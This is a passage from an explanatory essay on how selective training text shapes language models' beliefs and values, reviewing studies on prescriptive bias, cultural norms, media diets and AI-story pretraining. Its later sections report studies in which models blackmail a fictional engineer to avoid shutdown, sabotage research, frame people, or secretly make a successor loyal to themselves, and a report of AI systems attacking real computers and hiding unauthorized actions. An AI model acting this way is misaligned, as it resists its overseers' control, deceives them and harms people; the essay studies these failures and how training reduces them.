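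*Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling* (2026), an informal rerun on GPT-4o mini, found a shift towards the ideal in only 11 of 25 quantities. The model's answers shifted towards the ideal for sleep but away from it for sugary drinks. A test of 25 quantities on one small model can't overturn the larger study, but it suggests that the effect varies with the model and the questions.

A shift towards the ideal does not make an answer wrong either, because the original test measures the shift from the model's own stated average. If that average exaggerates a bad habit, a shift towards the ideal could bring the answer closer to the truth. The rerun compared 24 quantities with outside figures. The model's spontaneous number was closer than its stated average in 10 cases, further away in 8 and no different in 6.

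The models' ideals still have a moderate influence on their answers about facts. Sivaprasad and colleagues modelled their experiments on earlier psychology experiments that found the same tendency in people. However, the size of the shift in GPT-4's answers was unrelated to the size of the shift in people's (a correlation of −0.02), so GPT-4's ideals may differ from its users'.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

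An assistant also needs to know what people find acceptable, which differs from place to place. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* uses a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking, flirting and reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers then asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average ratings in each society.

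All four models underestimated how much societies differ. The variation between societies in their estimates was 43% to 49% of what the survey measured. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, the correlation across societies between their estimates and the survey's was between 0.23 and 0.33.

The models did best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary acts such as talking and reading a newspaper. The researchers suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over behaviour that some find vulgar. Reporting bias would produce this pattern. For example, guidebook writers warn travellers about kissing in public, but hardly any mention where it would be odd to read a newspaper. The researchers call this explanation provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

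Asking in the local language helped a little in a smaller test on 16 societies. It removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model, and raised the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12. But more variation didn't always mean more accuracy. When the researchers asked about four societies in each of their four languages, the added differences matched the survey more closely than before in only two of the models. None of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

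When the question named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. But these ratings were not especially close to what Americans had said in surveys. When societies were ranked by how closely their real survey results matched the models' ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th out of 90.

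Every model also rated behaviour as less acceptable than the respondents did, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on average. This could happen if people write down their disapproval more often than their tolerance. If so, the gap would be the closest thing in these studies to the distortion that news might cause. But the respondents had an average age of 28 and about 70% of them were students, so they may have been more tolerant than their societies as a whole. Cautious post-training could also have lowered the models' ratings.

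### Whose opinions models reflect

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with opinion polls and found that the models' answers leaned towards the views of particular demographic groups. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) lists this among several known problems with using models in place of survey respondents, along with too little variation between groups.

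In a larger comparison, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with statements and whether they thought most other people would. There were 4,407 statements, and each person judged 50. One was "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and nearly half of the people who judged it disagreed.

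Each respondent's score combined how often they agreed with the majority and how often they correctly predicted the majority's answer. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, did as well as or better than about 64% of people. The test measured agreement with the majority, which consisted of workers from one online platform, so a low score doesn't show that a model was wrong about the world.

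The models gave the same answer to both questions about 90% of the time. Their own answers may usually have matched the majority's view, or the models may have barely distinguished "I agree" from "most people would agree". A value learner has to distinguish the two because it must report people's values accurately even when trained to express different ones.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the scores of 24 of the models with their ratings on LMArena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. They found no significant correlation. They could easily have missed a modest one with so few models, but the result gives no reason to think that training a chatbot to please its users will improve its knowledge of what most people believe.

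### Text, post-training and wording

Selective text could still do harm despite the flattering results. News is only part of what models read, and other writing is selective in the opposite direction. Advice columns describe how people ought to behave, editors remove mistakes, and people who write about themselves often leave out their worst moments. A model could learn an overly kind view of people from such writing and an exaggerated view of crime from the news. None of these studies asked the models how common violence is, so they could have missed the exaggerated view of crime.

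Post-training could also have hidden a gloomier picture. Sivaprasad and colleagues tested Meta's Llama models before and after post-training, which is the best way to check. In the largest Llama 3 model they tested, the spontaneous number fell on the ideal side of the average for 73% of quantities before post-training and 78% afterwards. In the smallest, the share rose from 61% to 72%. Post-training strengthened a tendency that was already there. The researchers still consider its origin an open question, and nobody has published the same comparison for the whistleblower's motives.

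The lack of variation seems to come more from post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that models trained to follow instructions can describe how answers vary across a population, but fail to reproduce that variation when they give one answer at a time. It traces this failure to instruction tuning. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* found less diversity in models trained on preferences than in their counterparts without that training, though no model came close to human diversity. In the norms study, however, the models estimated each society's average directly, so a failure to simulate individual respondents can't explain why societies looked too similar.

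The wording of the question matters more in some tests than in others. Step-by-step reasoning greatly changed GPT-4o's predictions about gambles. In the norms study, however, every model still understated the variation between societies when the researchers asked directly how appropriate each behaviour was, and when they separately tried a scale from 0 to 100. That result is therefore less likely to be an accident of phrasing, but it could still come from either stage of training.

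Comparing a model before and after post-training can isolate the effect of post-training, but not the effect of selective text, because both versions were pretrained on the same text.

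## Training experiments that change the mix of data

Training otherwise identical models on different text is expensive, so most experiments of this kind use small models or train an existing model on additional text. The most direct test of the worry about distorted news coverage would be to vary the amount of crime news and then ask the model how dangerous people are. None of the experiments described here did that, but they do show that a small change in training text can greatly change a model's answers.

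### Models trained on one outlet's news

In *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) took copies of BERT, which had been trained only on Wikipedia and books, and trained them further, each on a week of coronavirus news from one outlet (CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio), typically about 380 articles. They turned questions from four Pew Research Center surveys in the spring of 2020 into sentences with a gap, such as one that could be completed to call the outbreak a "major" or "minor" threat to Americans' health. For each answer, they measured how much training on the news had changed its probability, and compared that change with the share of the outlet's audience who chose the answer.

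The correlation between the scores and the answers was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT before it was trained on any of the news. The scores still helped to predict the answers when the researchers controlled for each audience's age, education, race and sex, and they predicted best where more people were following the news very closely. However, the 0.46 covers all the questions and outlets together, so part of it may come from predicting which answers were popular with everyone rather than how Fox viewers differed from NPR listeners.

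Chu and colleagues repeated the exercise with economic news and 24 months of consumer confidence surveys, and the average correlation fell to 0.10. The correlation was 0.38 for questions about how the national economy had changed, but about −0.27 for questions about how people's own circumstances had changed. As with crime, people can judge their own circumstances directly and need the news mainly to learn about everyone else's.

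Training a model on a week of news was therefore enough to bring its answers closer to those of the people who follow that news. The experiment doesn't show that the news had the same effect on its audience, since people choose outlets that suit their opinions, and Chu and colleagues emphasise that they did not measure causation. They also compared the models with public opinion, not with the actual danger from the virus, so a model could get better at predicting what Fox viewers thought while becoming less accurate about the pandemic.

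### Stories about AI as training data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment. Misaligned behaviour includes deceiving the developers or resisting shutdown. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. A single run took roughly 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, which was too long for the team to repeat the runs and measure how much the results vary by chance.

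The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the total, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. For the remaining models, they added news articles, research papers, film summaries and other documents that they had existing language models write. One set of these documents showed an AI behaving badly when it faced a high-stakes choice, and the other showed it behaving well, often after considering and rejecting the bad option. The added documents made up only about 1% of those models' training data.

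The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts, and the added documents covered the scenarios in those questions. They based the other 1,503 on a textbook and deliberately wrote no documents for them.

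All the models then went through the same post-training on example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. "At the end" means the researchers added a tenth as many documents, all in the last billion tokens before post-training.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
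| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Bad examples added at the end | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Good examples added at the end | 1 | 1 | 15 |

The good examples had by far the largest benefit, which extended to the textbook questions. Post-training reduced the gap between the model with good examples throughout and the model with ordinary text from 36 percentage points to 22. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two models' figures were 9% and 34% respectively. Adding the good examples lowered average scores across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

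The evidence that ordinary web text does harm is weaker. A model that picked answers at random would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time, so the model may have scored 45% because it had little idea what an AI assistant would do, rather than because it had learned to expect misaligned behaviour. It also had a stronger tendency than the other models to pick whichever answer came first. Removing text about AI lowered the score to 31%, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as alarming text, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the alarming text was responsible.

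The good examples may also have worked partly because they resembled the test. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of fiction instead, including classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These did much worse than the targeted documents. The researchers suggest that most of the text in novels is plot and scenery, and that a small model may be unable to generalize from a story about a kind AI companion to a decision about its own successor.

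The documents that helped most were full of high-stakes dilemmas in which the AI always chose well. Nearly all of what AI systems do is routine, so a representative sample of their conduct would contain very few such dilemmas, and matching proportions therefore doesn't explain these results. The table also shows that timing matters as well as proportions. Before post-training, a small batch of documents at the end of training had a larger effect than ten times as many spread throughout it.

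These experiments concern how writers portray AI, and the results may not carry over to how they portray people. The test asks the model what it would do as an AI, so writing about AI is directly relevant. Stories about burglars, by contrast, don't describe the role a model plays when it helps someone with a spreadsheet. But the model may learn about people in the same way, by picking up from text what a certain kind of character usually does. If so, news coverage could affect how it expects neighbours, strangers or politicians to behave and what it advises people to do about them.

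Using Tice and colleagues' design, researchers could train identical models on different amounts of crime news, then ask each one how common theft is and, separately, whether theft is acceptable. If only the first answer changed, the news would be distorting the models' beliefs about people without harming their grasp of values.

### Whether post-training overrides the reading

Writing about AI may overrepresent alarming behaviour for much the same reasons that news does. A chatbot that tries to blackmail an engineer in a test makes headlines, while the ordinary questions that chatbots answer are rarely written about. Novelists need conflict, so they seldom centre a plot on a computer that does its job properly. If alarming articles also spread further than reassuring ones, people will copy, quote and discuss them more, which will add more alarming text to the training data. The Upworthy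 experiments give only mixed support to the idea that alarming articles spread further, because negative words in a headline increased clicks but fearful words reduced them.

The usual reply is that post-training overrides whatever a model has learned about AI from the web, and some of Tice and colleagues' results support this. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Post-training also removed most of the differences between the models on tests of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size, gave misaligned answers only 15% of the time, although nobody had added good examples to its training for this purpose. The comparison is rough because OLMo 3 differs from the experimental models in other ways, but good examples in pretraining are evidently not the only way to get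 a low rate of misaligned answers.

The table also contains evidence against the reply. Good examples still made a large difference after post-training, and so did bad examples added at the end. But Tice and colleagues used a fairly simple form of post-training. It left out several methods that leading developers now use, and its safety examples were mainly about refusing dangerous or abusive requests, while the test was about deception and power. Stronger post-training aimed at those problems might have removed the remaining differences.

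Other critics think the debate misses the main danger. They argue that more power could help an AI system achieve almost any goal, so a capable system could work out the advantages of seizing power without having read a story about it. Tice and colleagues' experiment can't settle this, because their models were too weak to carry out such a plan and only had to choose between two answers in the test.

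Even someone who accepts the worry has little reason to keep alarming writing away from models. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked far better than removing discussion of AI, and it worked almost as well when the alarming writing stayed in. A model that had read nothing about AI going wrong might also be less able to recognise it, and would be a poor adviser to anyone trying to prevent it. Adding millions of stories about well-behaved AI could cause a different problem, because developers want the model to behave like the AI in the stories without believing that every AI does. If the model took the stories as evidence about real systems, it might tell a worried official that AI is more reliable than it is.

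### Labelled conduct and toxic text

The comic strip *Goofus and Gallant*, from an American children's magazine, is a simpler example of useful but unrepresentative data. Two boys face the same situation, and Goofus behaves badly while Gallant behaves well. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2019) used the strip to train programs to distinguish between descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Earlier researchers had paid people to write stories for this purpose, but the comic already existed and already identified which behaviour was good and which was bad.

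The strip is a poor sample of how children behave, because half of the conduct in it is bad. Since good and bad conduct appear equally often, a learner that used the log-odds formula and ignored the boys' names would infer that children don't care whether they share their toys or snatch them. The names indicate which boy to approve of, and the matched situations make it easier to see what he did differently. The argument that condemnation in news can teach values applies more clearly to the strip, because every bad act in it is labelled as bad, however minor. These labels depend entirely on the magazine's idea of good manners.

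*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) went beyond judging which acts are acceptable and used a model of social norms to guide a machine that learns by trial and error. One source of reward scores how well the machine does its task, while the model of norms favours ways of doing it that people would find acceptable. This lets the task's designers concentrate on the task. The stories that the model of norms learned from also don't have to show how often anyone does anything, because the machine learns what works from its own experience.

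Toxic text, such as insults and slurs, usually comes without any such labels, and developers often filter it out. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of this filtering in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. When they removed the most toxic documents, about 9% of a large text collection, the toxicity of the resulting model's output fell by an average of 18% across three measures. The model also became worse at recognising toxic text, but only by about 1%. On these figures, filtering seems worthwhile, at least for a model that nobody will train further.

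Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested how toxic text in training data affects later attempts to make a model less toxic. They trained models on different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it initially produced more of it, but they were also better at classifying it, and their internal representation of toxicity was less mixed up with other concepts. That makes toxicity easier to suppress without damaging the rest of the model. Methods for removing toxicity worked better on the models that had been trained on toxic text.

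Tice and colleagues think something similar may explain why their model trained with bad examples throughout did better after post-training than the one trained with ordinary text. If so, the timing of the bad examples matters, because the same kind of text at the end of training left a model worse off.

Li and colleagues' result supports including examples of bad conduct in training data, since a model trained on very few examples of a kind of bad conduct is harder to train out of it. But they also found signs that too much toxic text makes toxicity harder to control again, and they leave the best amount as an open question. They have no reason to expect it to match the share of insults in ordinary conversation. They studied only toxicity, which is often visible in the words themselves. Dishonesty may be different, because a lie can look exactly like a true statement.

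### Training on reasons

In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, AI models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why the company's Claude 4 models did this and which kinds of training would stop it. They tested whether models would blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime.

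Kutasov and colleagues think the models misbehaved because their safety training barely covered situations like the test. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, while the test had the model working on its own with software tools. They think the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, probably from science fiction, about how AIs behave in such stories. Two findings fit this account. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even when the later training stayed the same.

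Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation similar to those in the test and didn't give in. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new responses by instructing the AI to think carefully about matters such as honesty and human authority, and removed these instructions before training. The AI again resisted temptation in every example, but it explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

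In another set of examples, the AI isn't tempted itself but advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma. Its answers are careful and in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Getting the same result with examples that tempt the AI took about 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of its conduct, whereas training on temptations mostly improved a model's behaviour when tempted.

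Most of the benefit came from a single step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the right subject matter was not enough and the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct is more effective than showing good conduct alone. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

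They also trained models on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, not blackmail. Their narrators described what the AI did and also what it was thinking, which news reports can rarely do for the people they cover. The improvement persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

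Stories therefore seem to have helped Claude much more than they helped Tice and colleagues' models. Claude is far more capable and may be better at applying a story's lesson to a different situation. The two teams also wrote different kinds of stories, and Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure what made theirs work. They wanted to show a psychologically healthy AI, for example one that could set boundaries and stay calm, but they concede that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked just as well.

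Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic seven months later, is less encouraging about this sort of training. *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

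The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on temptations generalised badly, and they warn that even a perfect score on their tests can't rule out misconduct elsewhere. Their advice examples show that some training carries over to some new situations, while Lindsey describes how often it doesn't. For value learning, this means explanations can fill some gaps in coverage, but developers can't count on them to fill all of them. A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong may still fail to apply that reasoning in a setting very unlike its training.

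### Labelling text by its source

Developers could also deal with selective text by leaving the mix alone and starting every pretraining document with a label for its source, such as "local newspaper", "private diary" or "police statistics". The model would then learn what each kind of source tends to contain, instead of combining them all into one picture. In effect, this would replace Chu and colleagues' separate models for each outlet with a single model that could switch between sources.

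Some indirect evidence suggests that models can keep labelled material separate. Claude's conduct depended on whether the AI in the scenario had its own name. Tice and colleagues trained a model on nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character with an invented name that appeared nowhere else, then told the model that it was this character. The model gave fewer misaligned answers than one trained on ordinary text, though more than one trained on the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues also cite research on "inoculation prompting", in which developers add explicit context to examples of bad behaviour so that the model doesn't learn to behave that way in general. Labelling a story as news might similarly stop a model from treating it as a sample of everyday life.

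A model can also learn what a label means but fail to apply it where it should. After Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on documents about its own values, the model gave different answers when they asked what Claude thinks and when they asked what it thinks itself. A model could likewise say, when asked, that newspapers over-report murders, but still overestimate the danger when a user asks whether to walk home. The students who received a warning about publicity in 1978 had a similar problem.

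Labels alone would not reveal the true proportions. Suppose a model learns that 83% of the encounters in the village newspaper are violent, compared with one in 500 in the villagers' diaries. It could infer that the two sources differ, but not that the true figure is one in 1,000. People may be more likely to write in their diaries on days when somebody hit them. The model would still need an outside count, such as one from villagers whom researchers asked to record every encounter.

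Labelled sources can sometimes help to measure each other's selection, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the newspaper reports five violent encounters, the village constable's logbook lists four, and two appear in both. The newspaper found two of the constable's four, so it probably reports about half of all violent encounters, and the total is about 10. In general,

estimated total = (number in first source × number in second source) ÷ number in both

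This works only if the two sources find events independently. If the reporter gets her stories from the constable, all four encounters in the logbook might appear in the newspaper, and the estimate would fall to five. In practice, crime reporters rely heavily on the police, so the method would tend to underestimate how much crime both miss.

Matching diary entries to newspaper reports is even less practical for peaceful encounters. The newspaper reports about one in 10,000, so researchers would need diary entries on about 10,000 of them to expect a single match. With that many entries, they could estimate the rate of violence from the diaries alone.
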